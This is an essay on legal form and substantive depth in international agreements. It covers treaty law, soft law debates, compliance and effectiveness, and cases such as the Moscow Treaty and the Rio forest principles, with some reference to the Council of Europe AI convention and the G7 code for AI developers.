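# Legal Form and Substantive Stringency in International Agreements, and What They Mean for AI Treaties

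## Treaties, pledges and what makes an agreement demanding

International agreements differ in whether they legally bind states and in how much they require states to change. These two properties often do not go together. In September 2024 governments began to sign a convention on artificial intelligence (AI) and human rights. The Council of Europe (2026), the 46-state organisation behind it, describes it as the first legally binding treaty of its kind, but each party may choose whether to apply the obligations to private companies or handle those companies by other means. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had issued a code of conduct with no legal force. In it, the G7 asks developers of the most advanced AI systems to test them before release, bring in outside testers and publish what the systems can and cannot do.

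Lawyers and political scientists worked out the vocabulary for comparing such agreements on older subjects, mainly arms control, trade and the environment.

### What makes an agreement a treaty

Most of the law of treaties is in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states concluded in 1969 and Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in 1980. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". A treaty can therefore go by a name such as convention, protocol, charter or accord. The test is whether the parties intended international law to govern the text, as the law professor Daniel Bodansky explains in *Legally binding versus non-legally binding instruments*, a chapter written shortly before the 2015 Paris climate conference.

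A written agreement between states that carries political or moral weight but no legal obligation is a pledge. A government that breaks a pledge may lose goodwill or face retaliation, but it has not broken the law. (Some writers call pledges "soft law", a disputed label that they also stretch to cover vague or unenforced provisions in treaties.)

The end of an agreement usually contains evidence of whether negotiators intended it to be legally binding. A treaty has final clauses, which set out how states express their consent to be bound and when the text enters into force. Bodansky points out that such clauses would make no sense in a document without legal force. Drafters who want a pledge to have a starting date tend to write that it "comes into effect". Sometimes drafters state the legal status explicitly, as in the 1992 statement on forests from the Rio Earth Summit, whose title begins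 "Non-legally binding". Intention can be harder to establish in other cases. The International Court of Justice once held that an exchange of notes through Saudi Arabia amounted to a treaty between Qatar and Bahrain, but Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, treats that arrangement as highly unusual, perhaps unique.

A document can be a treaty even if some of its sentences create no obligations. Drafters use "shall" for obligations and "should" for provisions that are not obligatory. The 1992 climate convention is a framework convention, a treaty that sets principles and institutions and leaves specific obligations to later protocols. Its parties "shall" do various things about climate change, but returning rich countries' emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 is only an aim.

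"Treaty" has a narrower meaning in US constitutional law than in international law, which can mislead readers of American sources. The US meaning covers only agreements that go to the Senate for its consent, so the United States can be party to an agreement that is a treaty under international law but not under US constitutional law.

### How a state becomes bound, and how it gets out

Signing a treaty does not usually bind a state to carry it out. Most large multilateral treaties also require ratification, the formal act by which a state tells the other parties that it consents to be bound, though negotiators can agree that signature alone is enough. In many countries the legislature must approve ratification first. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. Between signature and ratification, a state has a more limited duty under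 Article 18 of the Vienna Convention to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.

A treaty becomes binding only when it enters into force. Its own terms commonly require a certain number of ratifications first, and if it has no such terms, every negotiating state must consent. This can take a long time. The AI convention requires five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Although it is described as a "legally binding treaty", it did not yet bind anyone by mid-June 2026, when it had 21 signatories but only one ratification, from the European Union, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

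Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires the parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law to justify a failure to do so. A state can limit its obligations when it joins by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters the legal effect of a provision for that state. States may make reservations unless the treaty forbids them or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Another party is normally considered to have accepted a reservation if it raises no objection within twelve months of being notified, or by the time it joins the treaty, if that is later. Reservations apply reciprocally, so a state that exempts itself from a rule also loses the right to hold its partners to that rule.

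A state can also leave a treaty, and many treaties have a clause that allows this. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, for example, the United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and had left by August. If a treaty has no such clause, a state generally needs the consent of all the other parties to leave, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In those two cases, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Two parties to the same treaty can therefore have quite different obligations, for different lengths of time.

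### Legal force, depth and review

Raustiala separates three features of an agreement that people tend to conflate when they call it "strong" or "weak". Legal force is whether the agreement is a treaty or a pledge. Substance, or depth, is how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done; an agreement that requires little change is shallow. Review (Raustiala's word is "structure") covers the procedures for reporting, checking, judging or penalising the parties' performance. Depth and review come in degrees, but Raustiala argues that legal force does not, and this claim has drawn a good deal of disagreement.

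Precision, meaning how exactly a rule states what a party must do, is a separate property. Raustiala leaves it off his list because a precise rule is not always better, and because a vague standard can be effective if an institution is responsible for specifying it later. Precision does not depend on legal force. The Basel Accord of 1988, a pledge among bank supervisors, set minimum bank capital at 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, a more exact requirement than most treaties contain.

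Review can vary greatly while legal force stays the same. The rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, were as binding in law as those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which succeeded it in 1995. But under GATT, either side in a dispute could veto the report of the panel that heard it. Under the WTO, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) recount in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a report would stand unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it, and permission to retaliate would follow automatically. The reform became much less effective from December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body had too few members to hear cases and a losing government could therefore stall a report by appealing.

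A country can be punished without breaching a legal obligation. US law provides for trade sanctions against countries that undermine international conservation programmes, and Bodansky notes that these require no legal violation. Conversely, many treaties, perhaps most, have no court to apply them and hardly any sanctions to enforce them.

### Measuring depth

The standard definition of depth comes from Downs and colleagues. Their ideal measure is the share of the possible joint gains in a policy area that an agreement captures. Since nobody can calculate this for most subjects, they instead measure how far the agreement "requires states to depart from what they would have done in its absence". For an agreement that limits a harmful activity, depth is *b* − *r*, where *b* is the level of the activity that would have occurred without the agreement and *r* is the level the agreement permits.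 If *r* is larger than *b*, depth is zero. The measure does not depend on what states go on to do.

Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe the baseline *b*, which is what a country would have done without the treaty. Current conduct is a poor substitute because it may already be changing. Suppose that two countries each emit 100 units of a pollutant. Emissions in the first are already falling and would reach 85 by the treaty's deadline anyway, so a limit of 90 looks like a 10 percent cut but requires no extra reduction. Emissions in the second would have grown to 120, so a promise to stay at 100 has a depth of 20, even though emissions don't fall.

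Arms control treaties show this problem in practice. SALT II, the US–Soviet treaty of 1979, required significant reductions in missile launchers and bombers. It also let missiles with multiple warheads increase by 40 percent and total nuclear weapons, including permitted cruise missiles, by 50 to 70 percent. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, whom Downs and colleagues quote, saw a "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and what both sides were planning to build anyway. The START agreement of 1991 cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40 percent. These cuts look deep, but they are measured against the conduct of a Soviet state that soon ceased to exist, and its successor might well have cut its arsenal without a treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using either conduct at signing or the earlier year-to-year trend as the baseline, and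 they concede that both estimates are crude.

Depth also differs from one party to the next. Raustiala observes that powerful states can usually shape commitments to their liking, so a single verdict on an agreement tends to obscure that its obligations are deeper for weak states than for strong ones. The states that would have to change most are also the most likely to stay out. Depth varies among companies too. Some leading AI developers were already using outside testers when the G7 code appeared, so following it on that point meant much less change for them than for a firm that did no testing.

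Deep agreements are harder to sustain because a party can gain more by breaking a demanding rule while the others comply. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two states that each start with 100 percent tariffs, agree to equal cuts, and punish cheating by suspending the deal for a time. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. With an interest rate of 5 percent, a threat to suspend the deal for two periods can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to suspend it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the preferences assumed in the model, but in general, agreements in which each side would rather cheat need stronger punishments as they get deeper.

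How well punishment works depends on whether members can exclude others from an agreement's benefits. Low tariffs are a club good, which members can deny to outsiders and, if necessary, to each other. A stable climate is a public good, so even a country that did nothing to protect it benefits. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot impose obligations on such a country without its consent. Suspending a climate agreement is also a poor way to punish a violator, because governments that respond to pollution by polluting more hurt themselves too.

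### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is conduct that matches the rule, whatever the cause. Effectiveness is the change in conduct that the agreement causes. If every driver on a road does 90 kilometres an hour, a new speed limit of 130 will have perfect compliance and no effect. If the limit is instead set at 60, and half the drivers slow to 60 and the other half to 70, compliance is only 50 percent, but average speed drops by 25 kilometres an hour.

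States choose which rules to accept, so a high rate of compliance with treaties may mean that they keep difficult commitments or that they seldom make them. An observer cannot tell which from the compliance rate alone. Downs and colleagues compare states to school orchestras. A school board member counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that her district lost nothing when it cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She has overlooked the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier pieces.

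Bodansky, drawing on the economist Scott Barrett, treats an agreement's effectiveness as the product of the ambition of its provisions (roughly, their depth), the level of participation, and the degree of compliance. An agreement can fail if any one of these is too low.

### Four combinations

Agreements can have any combination of legal force and depth. The placements below are judgements about each agreement as a whole, and are subject to the difficulties with baselines.

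| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty** | SALT I Interim Agreement (1972): froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, plus those the Soviet Union was already building | INF Treaty (1987): abolished a whole class of US and Soviet missiles |
| **Pledge** | Rio forest principles (1992): set no target for any country's forests | Helsinki Final Act (1975): included human rights promises far from Soviet-bloc practice |

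There are agreements in all four cells, but governments negotiate legal force and depth together. A government that expects an agreement to be binding may ask for softer terms, or it may offer more because it trusts the others to deliver. Bodansky thinks that legal form can raise or lower ambition. If binding form improves compliance but reduces depth or participation enough, a treaty could change less than a pledge would have. The question is therefore whether the choice of legal force changes how much states will agree to do, and whether a demand for depth changes the legal force they will accept.

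## Whether legal bindingness comes in degrees

Testing whether legal force changes how much states agree to do requires a definition of legal force. For Raustiala, an agreement is either a treaty or a pledge. Many political scientists, and a good number of lawyers, think agreements can be more or less legal, and they call the less legal ones "soft law". The same text can therefore be classified in different ways. The 1992 climate convention is a treaty, but some writers class its main provisions on emissions as soft law.

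### Three scales of legalization

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives the best-known graded account, which measures an agreement on three scales: obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation means that a rule legally binds states, so that others may judge their conduct by the rules, procedures and arguments of international law. Raustiala leaves precision off his list. Delegation is how much authority states give third parties, such as courts and international agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

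The argument is that an agreement's legal character consists of obligation, precision and delegation, and that it comes in degrees because each of these does and each can vary without the others. Law is hardest when all three are high, or at least when obligation and delegation are. The varieties of soft law lie between that and no law at all. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act is moderately precise, delegates little and has no legal force.

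Abbott and colleagues also rank the eight combinations of high and low scores, giving obligation the most weight and precision the least, but they warn against reading the order strictly. For example, they decline to rank the vague but binding ozone convention of 1985 against Agenda 21, a detailed non-binding plan from the 1992 Rio summit. Any single scale of "legality" has this problem because it depends on weights that are largely a matter of taste.

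Abbott and colleagues' framework is closer to the yes-or-no view than it first appears. Their definition excludes both stringency and effects, and they note that a non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty. In *Introduction*, the opening article of the same journal issue, Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues add that more legalization is not necessarily better. In a footnote, Abbott and colleagues describe the obligation they want to measure as states' acceptance of a rule "as binding or not binding as a matter of international law", which sounds like a yes-or-no question.

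Their list of indicators is harder to reconcile with that footnote. It ranges from unconditional duties, through treaties with escape clauses and treaties that contain only exhortations, to texts that expressly disclaim legal force. Much of the list measures what a treaty requires rather than whether it is binding. The 1963 test-ban treaty, for instance, lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests. The clause makes withdrawal easier, but the ban applies in full to any party that has not withdrawn.

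### The case for a sharp line

The binary view rests on the test that defines a treaty, which is whether the parties intended international law to govern their text. They either did or did not, even if outsiders struggle to find out which. Vague wording, weak enforcement and small effects concern what a law contains or achieves, so on this view they cannot make it less of a law.

In *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?*, the French lawyer Prosper Weil (1983) objected that people used "soft law" for two unrelated things: binding rules that are too vague to constrain anyone, and precise texts without legal force, such as the later Basel standards for banks. He preferred to keep the term for the vague rules, because the precise texts were "simply not law at all". Boyle (1999), in *Some Reflections on the Relationship of Treaties and Soft Law*, identified a third meaning, which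 is law that is not readily enforceable through binding dispute settlement. A treaty can therefore be hard in one sense and soft in another, but Boyle is less troubled by this than Weil, as long as writers say which sense they mean.

Weil's worry was partly political. Knop (2020) explains in *Introduction to the Symposium on Prosper Weil* that Weil wanted international law to let very different states coexist and cooperate. He feared that the most powerful or most numerous states would impose their own values in the name of the "international community". Several contributors to the symposium think his view is outdated because international organisations have long since changed how law is made.

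Raustiala argues, more practically, that states choose legal form deliberately. Negotiators argue over it, and they write disclaimers when they want a nonbinding pledge, which would be odd if there were no line between binding and nonbinding agreements. Abbott and colleagues partly agree. They take the care states put into framing agreements as a sign that states believe the distinction matters.

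Raustiala also points out that domestic law is full of vague standards that everyone accepts as law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" without defining them. Abbott and colleagues, who use the same example, note that domestic courts turn such standards into detailed rules over time, whereas the governments that a vague treaty is supposed to constrain usually interpret it themselves. This is a good reason to expect vague treaties to achieve less than vague statutes, but it doesn't make the treaties less legal.

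Finally, he objects to writers who call a treaty soft because it has little effect. Their reasoning is circular. If a text counts as law only when it changes what states do, then law changes what states do by definition, and no research could show otherwise. Abbott and colleagues keep effects out of their definition for much the same reason.

Klabbers (2022), in *Inter-legality and the Conceptual Crises of Law*, bases a binary view of bindingness on how courts behave. Judges either apply an instrument as law or decline to, and they do not treat it as "a little bit binding". But Klabbers would presume that any text meant to steer behaviour is law, including guidelines and codes of conduct, until someone rebuts the presumption. The G7's code for AI developers would therefore be presumed to be law. Klabbers argues that bodies that avoid the formal route usually do so for convenience, or because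 they might lose a vote in parliament, and that they still want people to comply.

Governments probably do want others to follow the texts they agree to, but a government can want this and still refuse to answer for a text in court. If an express disclaimer is enough to rebut Klabbers's presumption that agreements are legally binding, his position is close to Raustiala's. Otherwise, states cannot make a nonbinding pledge even when they say that they are making one.

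### Law as practice

Olsson, in *Four Competing Approaches to International Soft Law*, attributes the appeal of soft law to the idea that a binary notion of law cannot accommodate increasingly complex international relations. Critics of a sharp line between law and non-law also think it relies too much on legal form. Christine Chinkin, in *The Challenge of Soft Law* (1989), argued that treaty form does not by itself create a hard obligation, because the terms may be too indefinite. Friedrich Kratochwil, in *Rules, Norms, and Decisions* (1989), argued that norms count as law because of how people use them to reason and justify decisions, rather than because of where they come from.

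*Interactional international law* (Brunnée and Toope, 2011) develops this idea furthest, building on the work of the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Brunnée and Toope think legal obligation needs three things. People must share an understanding that supports the norm. The norm must largely meet Fuller's eight criteria: it should be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey, fairly constant, and matched by what officials actually do. And states and others must keep applying the norm in a way that respects those criteria. On this view, these requirements distinguish law, "not form or pedigree", and a treaty without enough practice behind it becomes a dead letter. *International Law and the Practice of Legality* (Brunnée and Toope, 2018) describes the conclusion of a treaty as often just the beginning of a long process of building law.

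This helps explain why some treaties fade away while some pledges gain authority, which the binary view does not try to do. Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, make a similar objection to the three scales, which they think leave out legitimacy and custom. But Brunnée and Toope refer to a threshold, so they do not quite hold that law comes in degrees. They judge that the "responsibility to protect", an emerging norm about protecting populations from mass atrocities, has not reached that threshold. They disagree with Raustiala mostly about what makes a norm law. Their test also makes the effect of law harder to measure, because if matching practice helps make a norm law, then a finding that states' practice matches the law is partly built into the test.

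Boyle objects on more practical grounds that a non-binding text can acquire legal force later. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea refers states to "generally accepted" international standards, so recommendations of the International Maritime Organization can become obligatory even though the organization has no power to issue binding rules. Similarly, Goldstein and colleagues note that World Bank policies become legally binding on a borrowing state when the loan documents incorporate them. A defender of the binary view can answer that the duty comes from the convention or the loan, and that the standard only supplies its content. That seems right, but it also means that a pledge's legal effect can change while its wording stays the same.

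### Five questions about one word

Bodansky divides the question of whether an agreement is "binding" into five: whether the instrument is a treaty, whether the particular provision imposes a duty, whether it is precise enough to constrain anyone, whether a court can apply it, and whether anyone can enforce it. He treats the first two as yes-or-no questions, and precision and accountability mechanisms as matters of degree.

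| | Treaty? | Duty? | Precision | Courts | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO intellectual property rules | Yes | Yes | High | WTO panels | Authorised trade retaliation, which a losing state can now stall |
| Duty to "take steps" in the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Yes | Yes | Low | Some national courts | Expert review, no sanctions |
| Climate convention's aim of returning to 1990 emissions | Yes | No | Clear figure, obscure wording | None | Reporting, no sanctions |
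| Human rights promises in the Helsinki Final Act | No | No | Moderate | None | Review conferences |

Some of the answers constrain others. Courts can generally apply only legal instruments, so a pledge is normally out of their reach.

Bodansky admits that legal force is difficult, perhaps impossible, to define without circularity. He relies on what the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view", the sense among officials that following a rule is required rather than optional. This is a weakness in the binary position, because officials can hold that sense more or less strongly. The position is more defensible as a claim about how officials classify rules than about how seriously they take them.

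### Three hard cases

The 1966 Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is a standard example of a soft treaty. Each party undertakes "to take steps", "by all appropriate means" and within its available resources, towards the full realisation of rights such as health and education. Abbott and colleagues class this as a hortatory commitment that creates at best a weak legal obligation. On the binary view, a state that does nothing has broken the law, though a breach is hard to prove if the state has done even a little. The UN committee that reviews the parties' performance made this somewhat easier in 1990, when it advised that the steps must be deliberate, concrete and targeted, and must begin within a reasonably short time. This advice is a non-binding interpretation of a binding duty. The binary view, which treats imprecision as a separate property, describes this case better than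 "weakly legal" does.

In *Qatar v. Bahrain*, the two countries disagreed about whether minutes their foreign ministers had signed at Doha in December 1990 were a treaty at all. The minutes concerned the submission of their territorial dispute to the International Court of Justice. Both countries accepted that letters exchanged through Saudi Arabia in 1987 bound them, but Bahrain's minister said he had meant the minutes only to record a political understanding. The Court held in July 1994 that the minutes were an international agreement, whatever the minister had intended, because they listed commitments the two governments had accepted. It confirmed its jurisdiction in February 1995.

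Boyle cites the case to show that treaties and pledges can be hard to tell apart. The Court still gave a yes-or-no answer, which favours the binary view. But the case also weakens the argument from deliberate choice, because a government can be bound by a treaty that its own minister denies having intended. A document's status depends on the intention that its text and circumstances show, so a government that wants only a pledge would do well to say so in the document.

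The binary view is harder to apply to treaties that mix "shall" with "should" or "aim", as the climate convention and later the Paris Agreement do, because a single yes-or-no question cannot settle which parts are binding. Other clauses fall between clearly binding and clearly non-binding. The charter of the International Monetary Fund requires members to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, with due regard to their circumstances. Boyle finds the core emissions articles of the climate convention so cautious and obscure that he is unsure whether they create any real obligations, and he thinks such provisions are almost impossible to breach. According to the US State Department's manual, very vague wording is often a sign that the parties did not intend to be legally bound. It is more natural to describe clauses like these as more or less binding, and it matters little whether they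 are classed as binding or non-binding.

### A claim that could turn out to be false

Lawyers can mostly work with either description of legal bindingness, as all-or-nothing or as a matter of degree. The choice matters when someone claims that soft law allows deeper commitments than hard law, because whether that is true may depend entirely on what counts as "soft".

Boyle argues, for example, that states will accept more detailed and precise provisions in a non-binding text because the consequences of failing to meet them are smaller. This is plausible and testable as a claim about pledges, but it is contradictory if "soft" also means imprecise. The claim about depth has the same problem. A text too vague to set any permitted level of an activity requires no identifiable departure from the baseline, so soft law defined as imprecise is shallow whatever states do.

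The definition of "soft" can also make the claim true automatically. If a researcher counts hedged treaties as soft and measures depth by their stated goals, the Covenant becomes a very deep piece of soft law because its goals are enormous, even though its parties may have to do little in any given year. If "soft" instead means weakly enforced, the claim can be tested, but it becomes a claim about review.

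A testable version would be that, on a given subject, a given group of states will accept a larger required departure from what they would have done anyway in a pledge than in a treaty. The claim is false if the treaty would have required as much or more. A researcher has to classify legal force by the parties' intention and the wording of each provision, not by vagueness or results. Depth, the size of the required departure, has to be measured by comparing what the text requires with an estimate of what the states would have done anyway. The group of states has to stay the same because a pledge may attract reluctant governments that would never have joined the treaty.

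Precision and review should be measured separately, but whether to hold them constant is less clear. If states write pledges more precisely because they are pledges, comparing only equally precise texts isolates the effect of legal force but leaves out part of the effect of choosing a pledge. A negotiator deciding which form to propose would care more about the whole effect, including any resulting changes in wording and review, and measuring that could give the opposite result.

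## Why binding treaties often ask for little

The usual argument for expecting a treaty to require less than a pledge on the same subject concerns how governments guard against failure. Raustiala gives it in its fullest form, though some of the support comes from scholars who are much more hopeful about treaties than he is. It has five premises:

1. States care about being found in breach of a treaty.
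2. When they negotiate, they are unsure what compliance will cost and whether they will manage it.
3. They therefore promise less than they expect to achieve.
4. A state whose participation is essential can demand still weaker terms.
5. Campaigners and voters see legal form more easily than depth, so a government can satisfy them with a weak treaty.

### The compliance cushion

Governments go to some trouble to stay within treaties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how the Reagan administration handled the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems while trying to develop a missile defence in space. The administration set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to review every proposed test, and the unit cleared equipment that was too weak to work as part of a real defence. The unit's rules were secret, and the United States would probably have rejected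 the same reasoning from the Soviet Union. But an administration that did not care about breaching the treaty would have had little reason to review the tests. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman, 2003) attributes such caution to self-interest, since a state that violates an agreement loses reputation with other states and may also face direct sanctions.

How sure a government can be that it will comply with a treaty depends on the subject. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent is riskier, as Chayes and Chayes point out, because power companies and drivers produce the emissions. The government has to pass laws, write regulations and enforce them, and even rich Western states cannot be confident of the result. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* also treats uncertainty as one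 factor that shapes the relationship between an agreement's form and its substance.

A state that fears breaching a treaty and cannot predict its own performance has reason to leave itself a safety margin, or compliance cushion. Suppose a government expects its policies to cut a pollutant by 20 percent, but thinks any result between 10 and 30 percent is equally likely. If it promises 20 percent, it has an even chance of breaking the treaty. To reduce that chance to one in ten, it can promise only 12 percent, a cushion of 8 points. If better forecasts narrowed the range to between 15 and 25 percent, it could promise 16 percent at the same risk, a cushion of only 4 points.

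The cushion makes the promise shallower, but it does not always make the treaty less effective. Suppose the same government would have cut the pollutant by only 5 percent without a treaty. Its promise of 12 percent then has a depth of 7 points. But to be reasonably sure of reaching 12 percent, it has to adopt policies that it expects to deliver 20 percent, so the treaty causes an expected additional cut of 15 points. The same promise would have no effect if the government was going to cut by 20 percent anyway.

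Chayes and Chayes accept the core of this argument but dispute how much it matters. They write that states' estimates of the costs and risks of complying affect the bargain, and that essential parties may refuse stringent rules if compliance looks doubtful. Negotiations may then produce "a looser, more general engagement".

### What a good compliance record proves

Downs and colleagues' 1996 article criticised what they called the managerial school, a group of lawyers and political scientists that included Chayes and Chayes. As Downs and colleagues described it, the school held that states mostly comply with treaties, that enforcement has had little to do with this, and that states that fail to comply should be helped and persuaded rather than punished. Chayes and Chayes trace most apparent violations to ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity, and the time social and economic change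 takes. As remedies, the school favours better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing.

Downs and colleagues object that states choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may only show that treaties codify what states would have done anyway. They could not examine treaties that nobody attempted, so they looked for indirect signs of this selection. If enforcement were unimportant, many treaties should have sharply changed what states were doing without any threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues reviewed the arms agreements the United States had made since 1945 and found few such treaties, apart from some late Cold War ones whose depth is hard to judge because the Soviet Union was about to collapse.

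They also put the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals in the shallow group, arguing that most of the cuts came before states ratified it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because firms that cut production between signing and ratification may have been reacting to the treaty. Their evidence from trade and European integration is better. As the rules in those areas became more demanding, governments strengthened enforcement through the WTO's dispute system and greater powers for the European Court of Justice.

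Their other test looked at why violations happen, since violations should suffer less from selection than treaties do. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and an Italian one did the same. Downs and colleagues think that confusion cannot explain such cases. They also count two American aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, but the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for defences against air and submarine attack. That looks more like the ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe. They count the battleship *Yamato* too, but it was not a violation, because Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired.

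The examples from trade are stronger. European subsidies for wheat flour and pasta broke GATT rules, and few people blamed a misunderstanding. Governments were responding to domestic industries that wanted protection. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to GATT.

Both sides cite the history of oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 they began to require separate tanks for ballast water instead, and compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Managerialists attribute the improvement to a rule that made violations easy to see. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right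 certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Since the new rule made violations both easier to detect and more costly, this case cannot show which change mattered more.

Chayes and Chayes published their article three years before the critique, but it contains several possible answers. They assume that states generally comply with treaties, without claiming to have measured this, because the assumption is useful for improving treaties. They consider it no more provable than the view that states break treaties whenever it suits them. They also knew that a treaty can fail even when states comply with it. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high.

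Their best answer is that negotiation can change what states want. Preparing a treaty may take years of argument among ministries, legislators, outside groups and foreign governments, and officials may develop interests they did not have at the start. If so, the negotiations partly shape what a state is willing to do by the time it signs, and a researcher who uses conduct at signing as the baseline will underestimate what the treaty-making achieved. This argument is plausible but hard to test, and it can be used to excuse almost any shallow treaty.

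In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) replied to critics from the managerial school by reporting a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. This fits the theory that deep agreements need stronger enforcement. It does not show that adding enforcement to a shallow agreement would make it deeper, since the governments most committed to a problem may choose both. Downs and colleagues (1996) also conceded that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, but complained that policymakers know little about how to bring them about.

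In their model, states keep treaties shallow because they fear opportunism, which is deliberate breach by a party that profits while others comply. In the compliance cushion argument, a state promises less because it may itself fail to comply. Stronger punishment should therefore make deeper promises possible if states mainly fear being cheated, but lead to shallower ones if they mainly fear their own failure. The history of trade rules supports the first explanation. There is less reason to expect the same result where compliance is hard to predict and members cannot exclude violators from the benefits.

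### The Moscow Treaty and the demand for binding form

A newspaper can easily report whether an agreement is binding, but to report its depth it would have to estimate what governments would have done without the agreement. Raustiala argues that this difference lets governments meet political demand for a binding agreement with one that has little content. Campaigners do pay some attention to depth, however. Chayes and Chayes note that activists in every field complain about treaties that settle on the least common denominator.

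The 2002 Moscow Treaty on strategic nuclear weapons illustrates this demand. In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, and President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would respond in kind. The existing START limit was 6,000 for each side. The United States would have been content with a pledge, but Russia wanted a treaty, which would at least formally bind Bush's successors. Russia's interest in legal guarantees must have grown that December, when the United States gave notice that it would leave the ABM treaty. Two leading US senators, Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, also insisted that any agreement come to the Senate as a treaty.

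Russia got a legally binding treaty, and the United States kept nearly all of its freedom of action. The treaty required that by 31 December 2012 each side's total "not exceed 1700-2200" warheads, so a country with 2,200 would comply, and the lower figure had no legal effect. Each side could choose the make-up of its forces and store the warheads it removed. The treaty had no verification terms of its own and relied on START, whose inspections were due to end in December 2009, three years before the deadline. The treaty also expired on the day of the deadline, so a party could exceed the limit until the last day and again from the day after. Either side could withdraw on three months' notice.

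In July 2002 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told senators that the United States would have made its cuts under the Moscow Treaty whatever Russia did. If so, the treaty's depth for the United States was close to zero at signing. The Americans reached the permitted range in 2009, well ahead of time, so the treaty would look like a success if judged by compliance alone. A more detailed treaty, New START, replaced it in 2011.

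The case supports the claim that a weak treaty can satisfy a demand for binding form, but not that people were fooled. Senators complained openly about the missing verification and the expiry date, then approved the treaty 95 to 0. They seem to have preferred a weak treaty to none. The case also provides little support for the compliance cushion, because a government knows whether it can take warheads off its own missiles. Washington was protecting its freedom to change its mind, which a state may want even if it is certain that it could comply.

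### Veto power and the Forest Principles

A state has veto power if the others cannot achieve much without it, and it can usually get weaker terms by threatening to stay out. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which a new US administration rejected after more than ten years of talks. In 1994 other governments rewrote the convention's rules on seabed mining, largely to meet American objections, but the United States still did not join. Weaker states can gain some of the same power by acting together. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, a group of landlocked and otherwise disadvantaged countries, including Switzerland, Uganda and Nepal, held a crucial blocking position.

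The 1992 Rio summit shows that states can use a veto against either an agreement's terms or its legal form. The United States accepted the climate convention only after negotiators had given up binding targets for emissions. In 1990 the G7 had also called for a forest convention by 1992, but developing countries, led by Malaysia and India, opposed it. They saw forests as national resources and suspected that rich countries, many of which had cleared their own forests long before, were trying to restrict other countries' development. A forest treaty without the main tropical forest countries would have had little point, so the summit instead produced non-binding forest principles, which affirm each state's sovereign right to use its forests.

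The opponents won on substance as well as form, since the principles ask for very little. They could probably have had a treaty that asked for equally little, but they refused one. That is hard to explain if states simply trade depth for legal force, because a treaty that asked for so little should have removed the fear of breach. The opponents were probably thinking about later negotiations. Even an empty forest convention would have created a permanent forum in which other governments could press for binding protocols, so the opponents had reason to block the legal form itself. The broader agreement on forests that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2007 was also non-binding.

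Negotiators can sometimes avoid a veto by leaving reluctant states out. Downs and colleagues suggest limiting membership to states that will rarely need to break the rules, so that members can set and enforce deeper ones. They admit they do not know how often states really have to choose between depth and wide membership. The approach would not have worked for tropical forests, because the forests were in the reluctant states.

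### Whether states fear breach when nobody enforces the rules

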